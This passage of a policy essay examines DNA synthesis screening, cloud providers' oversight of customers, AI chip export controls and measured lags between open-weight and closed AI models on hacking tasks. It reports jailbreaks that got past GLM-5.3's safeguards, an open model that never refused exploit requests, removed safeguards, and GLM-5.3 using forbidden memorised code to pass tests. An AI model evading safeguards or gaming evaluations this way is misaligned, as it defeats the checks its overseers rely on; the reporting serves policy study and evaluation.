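The November 2026 policy goes well beyond the 2024 framework, which only asked manufacturers to build in screening. A machine that a federally funded laboratory buys must refuse any job not authorised by a verified screener, and may work offline only under conditions that NIST has verified. The extra hardware need not cost much, as SecureDNA runs on a $50 computer. Software alone is not enough, however. Baum and colleagues stress that the machine must be physically unable to start without a valid answer, and that tamper-resistant parts must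 protect this control.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rule covers only new machines, not those that laboratories already own. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require it. Private buyers can choose machines that lack screening, whether new or old. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary for their strategy and write that, as far as they can tell, no one works on the problem full-time.

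Gene synthesizers, unlike files, wear out and need supplies, but governments have made little use of this. If all new machines had good locks, unlocked ones would become rarer over the years, and a government could speed this up by paying for replacements. Each year that unlocked machines are still sold makes replacing them slower and more expensive.

### Who gets to decide

Gene synthesis is already fairly concentrated. *Safety by design* notes that a small number of firms specialise in gene-length DNA. Screening rules could concentrate the industry further, because a large company can spread the cost of experts, records and audits over many orders. Mehta and Hopkins warn that established firms stand to benefit from rules that small ones struggle to follow. Free tools reduce this advantage, but companies still need staff to answer customers' emails and investigate whether a laboratory is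 real.

Screening services are concentrated too, because nearly all the firms that sell them are American. Under the new policy, NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern, verify the screeners and test the suppliers, while the health department decides which suppliers appear on the approved list. A supplier removed from the list would lose all its federally funded customers. This gives the two agencies a lot of power, but they have to use it within published rules, and scientists can still choose between suppliers.

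Secrecy makes this power harder to check. SecureDNA protects customers' designs from the people who run it, so it is more private than sending every order to an outside firm. But its screening list is also secret, and Baum and colleagues suggest that governments could one day use it to screen for threats they have not publicly acknowledged. A scientist might then be unable to find out why a harmless order had failed. To avoid refusals, a biosafety officer can issue a digital certificate that lets an approved laboratory order what it needs. University scientists will find these certificates easy to get, but someone at a small start-up, or in a country without such officers, may have to pay a commercial service to vouch for them.

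Screening seems to have caused honest customers little trouble so far. Baum and colleagues expect that SecureDNA would wrongly refuse about four sequences a day if it screened all the DNA made in the world. A government could abuse a screening list to stop research it disliked, but this would be a much narrower power than reading everybody's messages, because the list covers particular sequences that most customers never order.

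### One repair, many providers

Central provision made it possible to fix the screening software. Once the toolmakers updated their products, every supplier using them could benefit without customers having to do anything. If thousands of laboratories had been running their own offline synthesisers in 2023, each would have needed the update, and a laboratory with bad intentions would have declined it.

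Suppose each company catches a dangerous order 90% of the time, and a buyer tries five companies. If the companies' mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will ship the DNA and a 99.999% chance that at least one will catch the order. Refusal alone is therefore poor protection against a persistent buyer, but refusing the order and calling the FBI is much better. However, companies that use the same software tend to miss the same sequences. If all five missed exactly the same orders, trying more companies would not improve the buyer's chances, but 10% of dangerous orders would get past every company undetected.

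This is a good argument for having several different screening tools, and for reporting. The November policy requires verified screeners to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities. SecureDNA could in principle also detect when fragments of one virus are on order from several suppliers, without learning who the customers are, but only if most suppliers joined. Orders placed with a supplier that doesn't screen would still go undetected, however good the other suppliers' screening is.

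If suppliers kept scrambled copies of every order, investigators could also use them after an attack to trace where the DNA came from, though nobody has yet had to do this. The prospect of being traced might deter some attackers.

Some attackers would never order synthetic DNA from a supplier. Baum and colleagues assume that states can make any DNA they want, and Gronvall points out that there are many ways to modify an organism without synthesising its genes from scratch. She supports screening but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural or accidental pandemic.

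## Operating records: cloud computing

A cloud company usually doesn't know what its customers do with the computers they rent, whereas a DNA company reads each sequence before making it. But the cloud company can limit or disconnect any customer within minutes.

### What the provider sees

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked out from interviews and privacy policies what cloud companies know about their customers.

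| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Often, by giving false details |
| Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, though the work will probably run more slowly |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers do | Partly, at the same cost |
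| Code and data | No | There is usually no need to |

Cloud providers deliberately avoid looking at customers' code and data, since few businesses would rent machines from a company that read their files. They rely on cruder controls instead. Providers usually limit how many machines a new customer can rent, and the customer has to ask for a higher limit. Outsiders can complain if a customer's machines attack them, and the provider can suspend the account. Heim and colleagues found that suspending accounts is easy and common, but a provider cannot block one particular AI model without looking at the customer's code or data.

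A cloud provider can use billing records to calculate an upper limit on the size of AI model a customer could have trained. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so a customer who rents 10,000 of them for 90 days can perform at most about 8 × 10^25 operations. The provider still would not know whether the customer had trained one large model or many small ones, or what the models were for.

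Recognising the type of work is harder. Heim and colleagues describe an experiment in which a program used measurements from the chips to tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. They warn that real customers' work varies more than the test jobs did, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. If 10 jobs in 10,000 were of a kind that a regulator wanted to know about, a program that classified 95% of all jobs correctly would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 500 others by mistake. A customer could also hide work by splitting it between several providers, much as money launderers split their deposits.

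### Stolen accounts and false names

Criminals who break into cloud accounts often want free computing. In 2021 Google examined 50 recently hacked machines on its cloud and found that intruders had used 86% of them to mine cryptocurrency (earn digital coins by doing calculations) and 8% to attack other targets. In 58% of cases the mining software was on the machine within 22 seconds of the break-in, too quickly for a human reviewer to stop it. Checking customers' identities would not have helped either, because the accounts belonged to real customers, many of whom had weak passwords or none.

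Identity checks are more useful against people who open accounts under false pretences. In 2021 a Nebraska man, Charles Parks, signed up with two cloud companies under several personal and business names. He persuaded them to raise his quotas and let him pay later, then used $3.5 million worth of computing to mine less than $1 million worth of cryptocurrency. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. The companies did not notice in time even though their own money was at risk, so they are probably no better at noticing customers who pay their bills and harm somebody else.

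Fraudsters and hackers also rent ordinary servers to run their operations. In January 2025 the security company Silent Push reported that Funnull, a firm that hosted sham investment websites, had rented more than 1,200 internet addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. The two companies had already shut down almost all of them, but Funnull was getting new ones every few weeks. The US Treasury sanctioned Funnull that May and linked it to more than $200 million in losses that American victims had reported.

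Nobody outside the cloud providers knows how much of this abuse they catch, and the providers may not know either. Amazon said it had stopped 1.3 million attacks by hijacked machines on its network in the first months of 2023, but gave no estimate of how many it had missed. Outsiders could find out more by testing providers, as Esvelt's students did with DNA. In 2014 two security researchers, Rob Ragan and Oscar Salazar, ran a similar test on about 150 online services that offered free accounts. Two-thirds asked for nothing beyond an email address, and the researchers assembled roughly 1,000 free machines and briefly mined cryptocurrency on them. Providers have presumably improved since then, so somebody should repeat the test.

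A customer whom Amazon bans can also rent servers elsewhere. So-called bulletproof hosts advertise that they ignore complaints, and in February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on one of them, the Russian company Zservers, for renting servers to users of the LockBit ransomware. A ban still delays the criminal, and a bank or network operator can block all traffic from a disreputable host more easily than it can block Amazon's.

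### Proposals to make cloud companies gatekeepers

In January 2021, weeks after the discovery that Russian spies had run part of a large hacking campaign from servers in the United States, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write identity rules for cloud companies. The rules proposed three years later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to Friedman's *Commerce Dept. proposes rule establishing parameters to verify foreign customers* (2024), officials explained that foreign hackers had used American cloud services to steal data, spy and threaten critical infrastructure.

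The proposal would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* adds that the Commerce Department could have blocked some customers or set conditions on their use of the cloud.

The department has apparently never finished the rule. In 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as not enacted, and there has been no public sign of a final version since. The rule would have covered only foreigners, so it would not have applied to Parks, who lived in Nebraska. Providers would still have had to check every customer to some extent, since they cannot know who is foreign without asking.

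Heim and colleagues proposed a larger role for cloud companies, which would help AI developers keep their models secure, record how much computing each customer used, verify customers' claims about their work, and cut off customers who broke the rules. To protect privacy, most of this would apply only to customers who rent enough chips to train the most advanced models. There are few such customers, so a provider could investigate each one as thoroughly as a bank investigates a risky client.

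I think this is a sensible way to watch the training of very large models, but it would do little about the abuse that providers see, because miners and fraudsters use small numbers of ordinary machines. A person who wants to run DeepSeek's V4-Pro with its safeguards removed needs about eight chips, far too few for any such scheme to detect.

Cloud providers acting as gatekeepers would also have a conflict of interest. The largest cloud companies, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, either develop advanced AI themselves or have invested in companies that do, so they would often be checking themselves or a business partner. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's internal use of its own chips, but someone outside the company would have to check that use.

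### Renting chips that one may not buy

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. For most of that time a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 official opinion that providing computing power over a network is not an export. The Commerce Department confirmed that view in 2014.

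Chinese organisations used the gap to reach restricted American technology without smuggling it. Reuters reported in 2024 that at least 11 of them had sought access through cloud services. Shenzhen University paid about $28,000, through an intermediary, for time on Amazon machines with Nvidia chips it could not have bought. In March 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with 60 hard drives full of training data and used the data on about 300 rented servers.

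Members of Congress have proposed two remedies:

- The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access to American technology if its use could pose a serious risk to national security, as Baker McKenzie, a law firm, explains. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* showed it in the Senate Banking Committee in August. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.
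- The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, is much milder. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

On 16 November 2026, without waiting for the Senate, the Commerce Department issued a rule that took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance".

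This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800, as does an H200. The threshold is equal to about 760 of either chip. A data centre could therefore run about 95 copies of V4-Pro for Chinese customers without reaching it. The rule is aimed at companies that train large models and does not restrict smaller users.

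Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer across several connected buildings. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". They must also identify their end users if they serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). This is a know-your-customer rule, though a narrower one than the 2024 proposal. It is too new to have a record, and its effect will depend largely on how easily a Chinese company can rent through a firm that appears to be based elsewhere.

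### Chips that people own

A government's best opportunity to control privately owned chips is when they are sold. American policy on such sales has been erratic. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences for some advanced chips going to China and began deciding case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In March it withdrew a draft rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips worldwide (PYMNTS, *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments*, 2026). In May it clarified that companies headquartered in China need a licence even for chips they will use elsewhere (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026).

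Under the January rule, the total performance of the chips an exporter sends to China may be at most half that of the chips shipped to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the buyer in China must vet its own customers and stop anyone on an American blacklist from using the chips remotely. In effect, the United States is relying on Chinese companies to keep the Chinese military from using the chips, and American officials will struggle to check whether they do.

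Smugglers avoid all these conditions. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Its workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

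The largest current dispute concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including to Chinese customers. American officials suspect that it also sent chips to China and have been investigating since 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to it, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its premises. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, as AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports.

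Megaspeed denies breaking the law. It says inspections by American officials, Malaysian officials and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers, and Nvidia has called the claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Singapore is still investigating whether the company broke Singaporean law. Malaysia has opened an inquiry into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware it had imported, and Singapore has charged an executive over suspicious purchases of 917 servers, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports. The dispute has continued for more than a year after inspectors visited the company in person, so chips that change hands several times must be very hard to track.

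Location checks might help. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, since the connection may be bad. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software of roughly this kind, which customers could choose to install. ABC News reports that some senators want the Commerce Department to track chips.

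Nvidia opposes mandatory remote off switches in chips, and in August 2025 its chief security officer cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The comparison is reasonable for such a switch, which hackers or a foreign government could try to use. It is weaker for a location check, since stealing a chip's location does much less harm than stealing an encryption key. The bigger problem with a location check is that it does not identify the chip's users, so a chip that stays in Malaysia passes even if every customer is in Beijing.

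### How concentrated the market is

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that three American companies received more than 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure revenue in the last quarter of 2025. Amazon had about 28%, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%.

Market shares matter more because customers cannot easily leave. The Competition and Markets Authority, the British competition regulator, found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on rented computing, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. Customers have to pay to move their data out, and must often rewrite software built around one company's services. The regulator also found that Microsoft harmed competition by charging more for some of its software when customers ran it on Amazon's or Google's cloud.

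Both companies rejected the findings and argued that the market was competitive and attracting new investment. They have a point about investment, but a company that can choose any provider when it starts can be stuck with its choice ten years later, when it has far more to lose from being cut off.

### Customers who were cut off

Parler was a social network popular with supporters of President Trump. Three days after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon gave Parler little more than a day's notice that it would stop hosting the service. Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence, and concluded that Parler could not moderate its users. Parler sued, alleging that Amazon had breached their contract and conspired to help Twitter. A judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about five weeks until it found another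 host.

The other three cases all date from 2025 and involve Microsoft. In February the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft says it never suspended services to the court as a whole and was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It is still unclear who switched off the account. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

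Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and the Russian company Rosneft owns 49% of it. In July the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara, and within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, although EU sanctions had no legal force in India. Nayara went to court in Delhi, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, before the court had ruled, and said it was in talks with the EU about continuity of service.

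In August The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a vast number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had found no evidence in an earlier review that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. After the report it reviewed the matter again, found support for parts of the report, and in September disabled some of the storage and AI services the unit was using. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data. Israeli officials said the unit's operations had not been harmed. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere.

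People who worry about concentrated power tend to cite the Khan and Nayara cases, while the Unit 8200 case looks more like a provider restraining a powerful state. Microsoft used the same power in all three. It learned about Unit 8200's recordings from journalists, because providers do not read customers' files, and by then it could do little about them.

Parler lost its request in court and Nayara never got a ruling, so customers have little reason to expect a quick remedy. Better identity checks might at least make some cut-offs narrower. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company disabled them for everyone because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The same checks would also make it easier for a government to order a company to cut off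 one person.

### Outages, and the failures of people's own machines

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted services around the world. Two copies of an automatic program interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of a database that many other Amazon services depend on. Engineers restored the address in less than three hours, but by then the failure had spread, and full recovery took about 15 hours.

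The outage hit Snapchat, Roblox, several British banks and the British tax authority's website. It also hit Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messaging app. A fault at Amazon could stop Signal's messages from arriving even though Amazon could not read them. Downdetector, a website where people report problems, received more than 17 million reports, the most for any outage that year. A Microsoft failure nine days later lasted about eight hours, and one at the network company Cloudflare in November lasted about six.

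Physical attacks can do longer-lasting damage. In March 2026 drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and the company advised customers there to move their work to other regions.

People notice a failure at Amazon far more than the failure of a dentist's server, and nobody sees the fraud or break-ins that a provider prevents. These events are therefore not good evidence that companies should run their own servers. Heim and colleagues judge that large cloud companies give customers a basic level of security that many could not achieve themselves, but that it is almost certainly not enough against state-backed hackers.

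Microsoft offers email both as a cloud service and as software that customers run themselves, so the security of the two can be compared. In early 2021 hackers used flaws in the self-run version to break into tens of thousands of organisations. The flaws did not affect the cloud version, but customers running their own had to install a patch, and many were slow to do so. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to break into the cloud version. That breach affected far fewer customers, though they included senior American officials.

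Governments' own data centres can fail too. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre stopped hundreds of public services and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which had no outside backup. Ukraine fared better with the cloud. Shortly before the Russian invasion of February 2022, it changed its law to let it move government data abroad. A Russian missile hit one of its data centres soon after the invasion began.

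For most organisations the cloud is probably the safer choice, but its failures are more likely to affect many of them at once. If 1,000 hospitals run their own computers and each loses them for 20 hours a year at different times, patients can usually go to another hospital. If all 1,000 use one provider and lose their computers for the same 15 hours, total downtime is lower but the harm may be much greater. A hospital can reduce this risk by keeping its most important systems on its own machines or with a second provider, but it has to pay for this even in years without an outage.

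## Capability tests: how far open-weight AI trails closed AI

The developer of a closed AI model can refuse dangerous requests, but this achieves much less once people can download an equally capable open-weight model. The value of the developer's safeguards therefore depends partly on the lag, the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one. Most of the careful measurements concern hacking, and in mid-2026 they showed a lag of roughly four to seven months.

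### How researchers measure the lag

The basic method is to give new open-weight models and older closed ones the same tasks and look for matching scores. If an open-weight model released in June does as well as a closed model released in February, the lag is four months.

Models have rarely all taken the same tests, however. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) handles this with a method designed for school exams. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better should solve it 91% of the time.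 The method gives each model a single ability score, which is misleading for a model that is good at finding software flaws but bad at exploiting them.

Luck can also distort the result. *How far behind are open models?* explains that the first model to pass a given score has often had a lucky run. Testers usually try more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to be lucky, which can make the lag look longer than it is.

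A measured lag also shows only how long ago closed models could first do what open-weight models do now. Defenders would rather know how soon open-weight models will match today's best closed models, but nobody can measure that until it happens.

### The British study

The most detailed public comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro and also GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

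The first test consisted of 70 short hacking tasks. AISI rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

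The second test simulated an attack on a company's network, with 32 steps and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. V4-Pro must therefore have been more than seven months behind the best closed models on this test, so AISI's headline figure of four to seven months slightly understates its lag.

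The lag had been longer for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, which AISI found to be 6 to 10 months behind in internal tests.

AISI acknowledges several limits of its tests. The simulated network had no defenders, and AISI did not penalize models for setting off alarms. When a model got stuck, AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. AISI also had fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the network result as weaker evidence. It warns that the measured lag does not predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

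### The American tests

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. Its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. How far GLM-5.2 trailed the newest closed models depended heavily on the test:

| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
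| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| School mathematics competition | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The last two rows show hardly any lag, but those tests have become too easy to separate the models.

In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open release. It reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it six and seven times.

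The testers also asked Kimi K3 to write code to exploit each of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. It made some progress but never reached the last stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

### GLM-5.3

An open-weight model got past that last stage within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and withheld the weights for about two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) presented Anthropic's tests of the model in September. GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a summary on a web host's blog. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates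 were 12% and 14%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so the lag on this test was under five months.

Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's and would benefit if governments restricted open-weight ones. The study also makes Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos Preview look wise. The comparison of safeguards deserves the most caution, because Anthropic chose the techniques and may have trained its own models to resist them. The capability result is more credible, because a company has little commercial reason to tell customers that a rival's free model nearly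 equals one of its own, and because CAISI had already said on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

KrASIA reports that Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 level with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but well behind it at building exploits (54.4% against 78.0%).

Results from two more tests came out in late October. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested the model on 13 multistage attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three at least once, the best result of any open-weight model Irregular has tested. Irregular first saw similar progress in a closed model with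 GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months.

Research groups that combine many tests get figures in between. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that the research organisation Epoch AI built from about fifteen hacking benchmarks. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and estimated a lag of 5.7 months. Lyptus also found that the length of hacking task the best models can complete, measured by how long a human would need, had been doubling every 5.7 months, so open-weight models could manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

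| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking, open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
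| Lyptus Research | Hacking, open-weight models in general | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

It is unclear whether the lag is still shrinking. AISI's estimates fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but Barry's later estimate for GLM-5.3 is no shorter than AISI's for GLM-5.2. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a three-month lag in general ability. These differences are small enough that the choice of tests could explain them.

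### Why the lag is short

Developers learn from each other's publications. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not explain the training in detail. DeepSeek matched it on one measure 4.3 months later with an open-weight model, R1, and published a paper describing its method, which any other developer could then use.

Reaching a given level of ability also takes less computing over time. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148 for general ability, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing used for GPT-5, although it labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative. Some improvements don't require a new base model. Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to further training of the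 same base model, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Part of this training was practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments.

The most contentious explanation is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Z.ai was not among the three, but researchers at the software company Graphistry suspected, without proof, that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

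Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert both think that distillation does not fully explain the capabilities of open-weight models. Anthropic's own figures support this view in DeepSeek's case, since DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also supports it, because the model nearly equalled Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building exploits, although only selected partners had access to Mythos Preview. Z.ai could still have learned a good deal from publicly available closed models.

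If distillation is the main cause, closed developers could lengthen the lag by checking who their customers are and banning suspicious accounts, but these measures would do little to slow open-weight developers if they mostly rely on published methods and their own training.

### Are the tests fair?

Some benchmarks probably overstate how capable open-weight models are. Test questions and answers circulate on the internet, and a model trained on them can score well without being able to solve new problems. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in ability. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private.

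Irregular found a similar problem when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used code memorised in training. In separate tests, the model kept reproducing memorised code even when Irregular had forbidden it. Closed models use memorised code too, so memorisation makes all the scores less reliable but doesn't necessarily change the lag. Memorised code can also help a real attacker, because many targets run open-source software.

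Other testing choices make open-weight models look worse than they are. AISI says it probably underestimated them slightly because it did not adapt its set-up to each model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The amount of computing allowed matters even more. When Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3-Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of the tasks it could complete, measured by how long they take a human, rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. An attacker who is willing to wait can let a model use more computing than a tester does.

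Attackers can also combine models, which tests of one model at a time don't measure. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) tested V4-Pro and an older Z.ai model on ten hacking scenarios. V4-Pro was weaker on its own but approached the problems differently, so the two together could do more than either alone.

A larger problem with using these scores to judge misuse is that CAISI measured the closed models' abilities with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off. A criminal with an ordinary account gets the version with safeguards. GLM-5.2, by contrast, never refused when CAISI asked it to develop exploits. For some attackers, a lower-scoring open-weight model may already be more useful than the best closed one, and the practical lag may be close to zero.

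### What it costs to run an open-weight model

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. The eight chips that V4-Pro needs cost about a quarter of a million dollars to buy, but renting eight chips at an illustrative $4 per chip per hour would cost about $770 a day. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented chips.

An attacker can also pay a hosting company for each token. AISI calculated the following costs from the developers' advertised prices:

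| Model | One 100-million-token network attack |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| V4-Pro | $1.19 |

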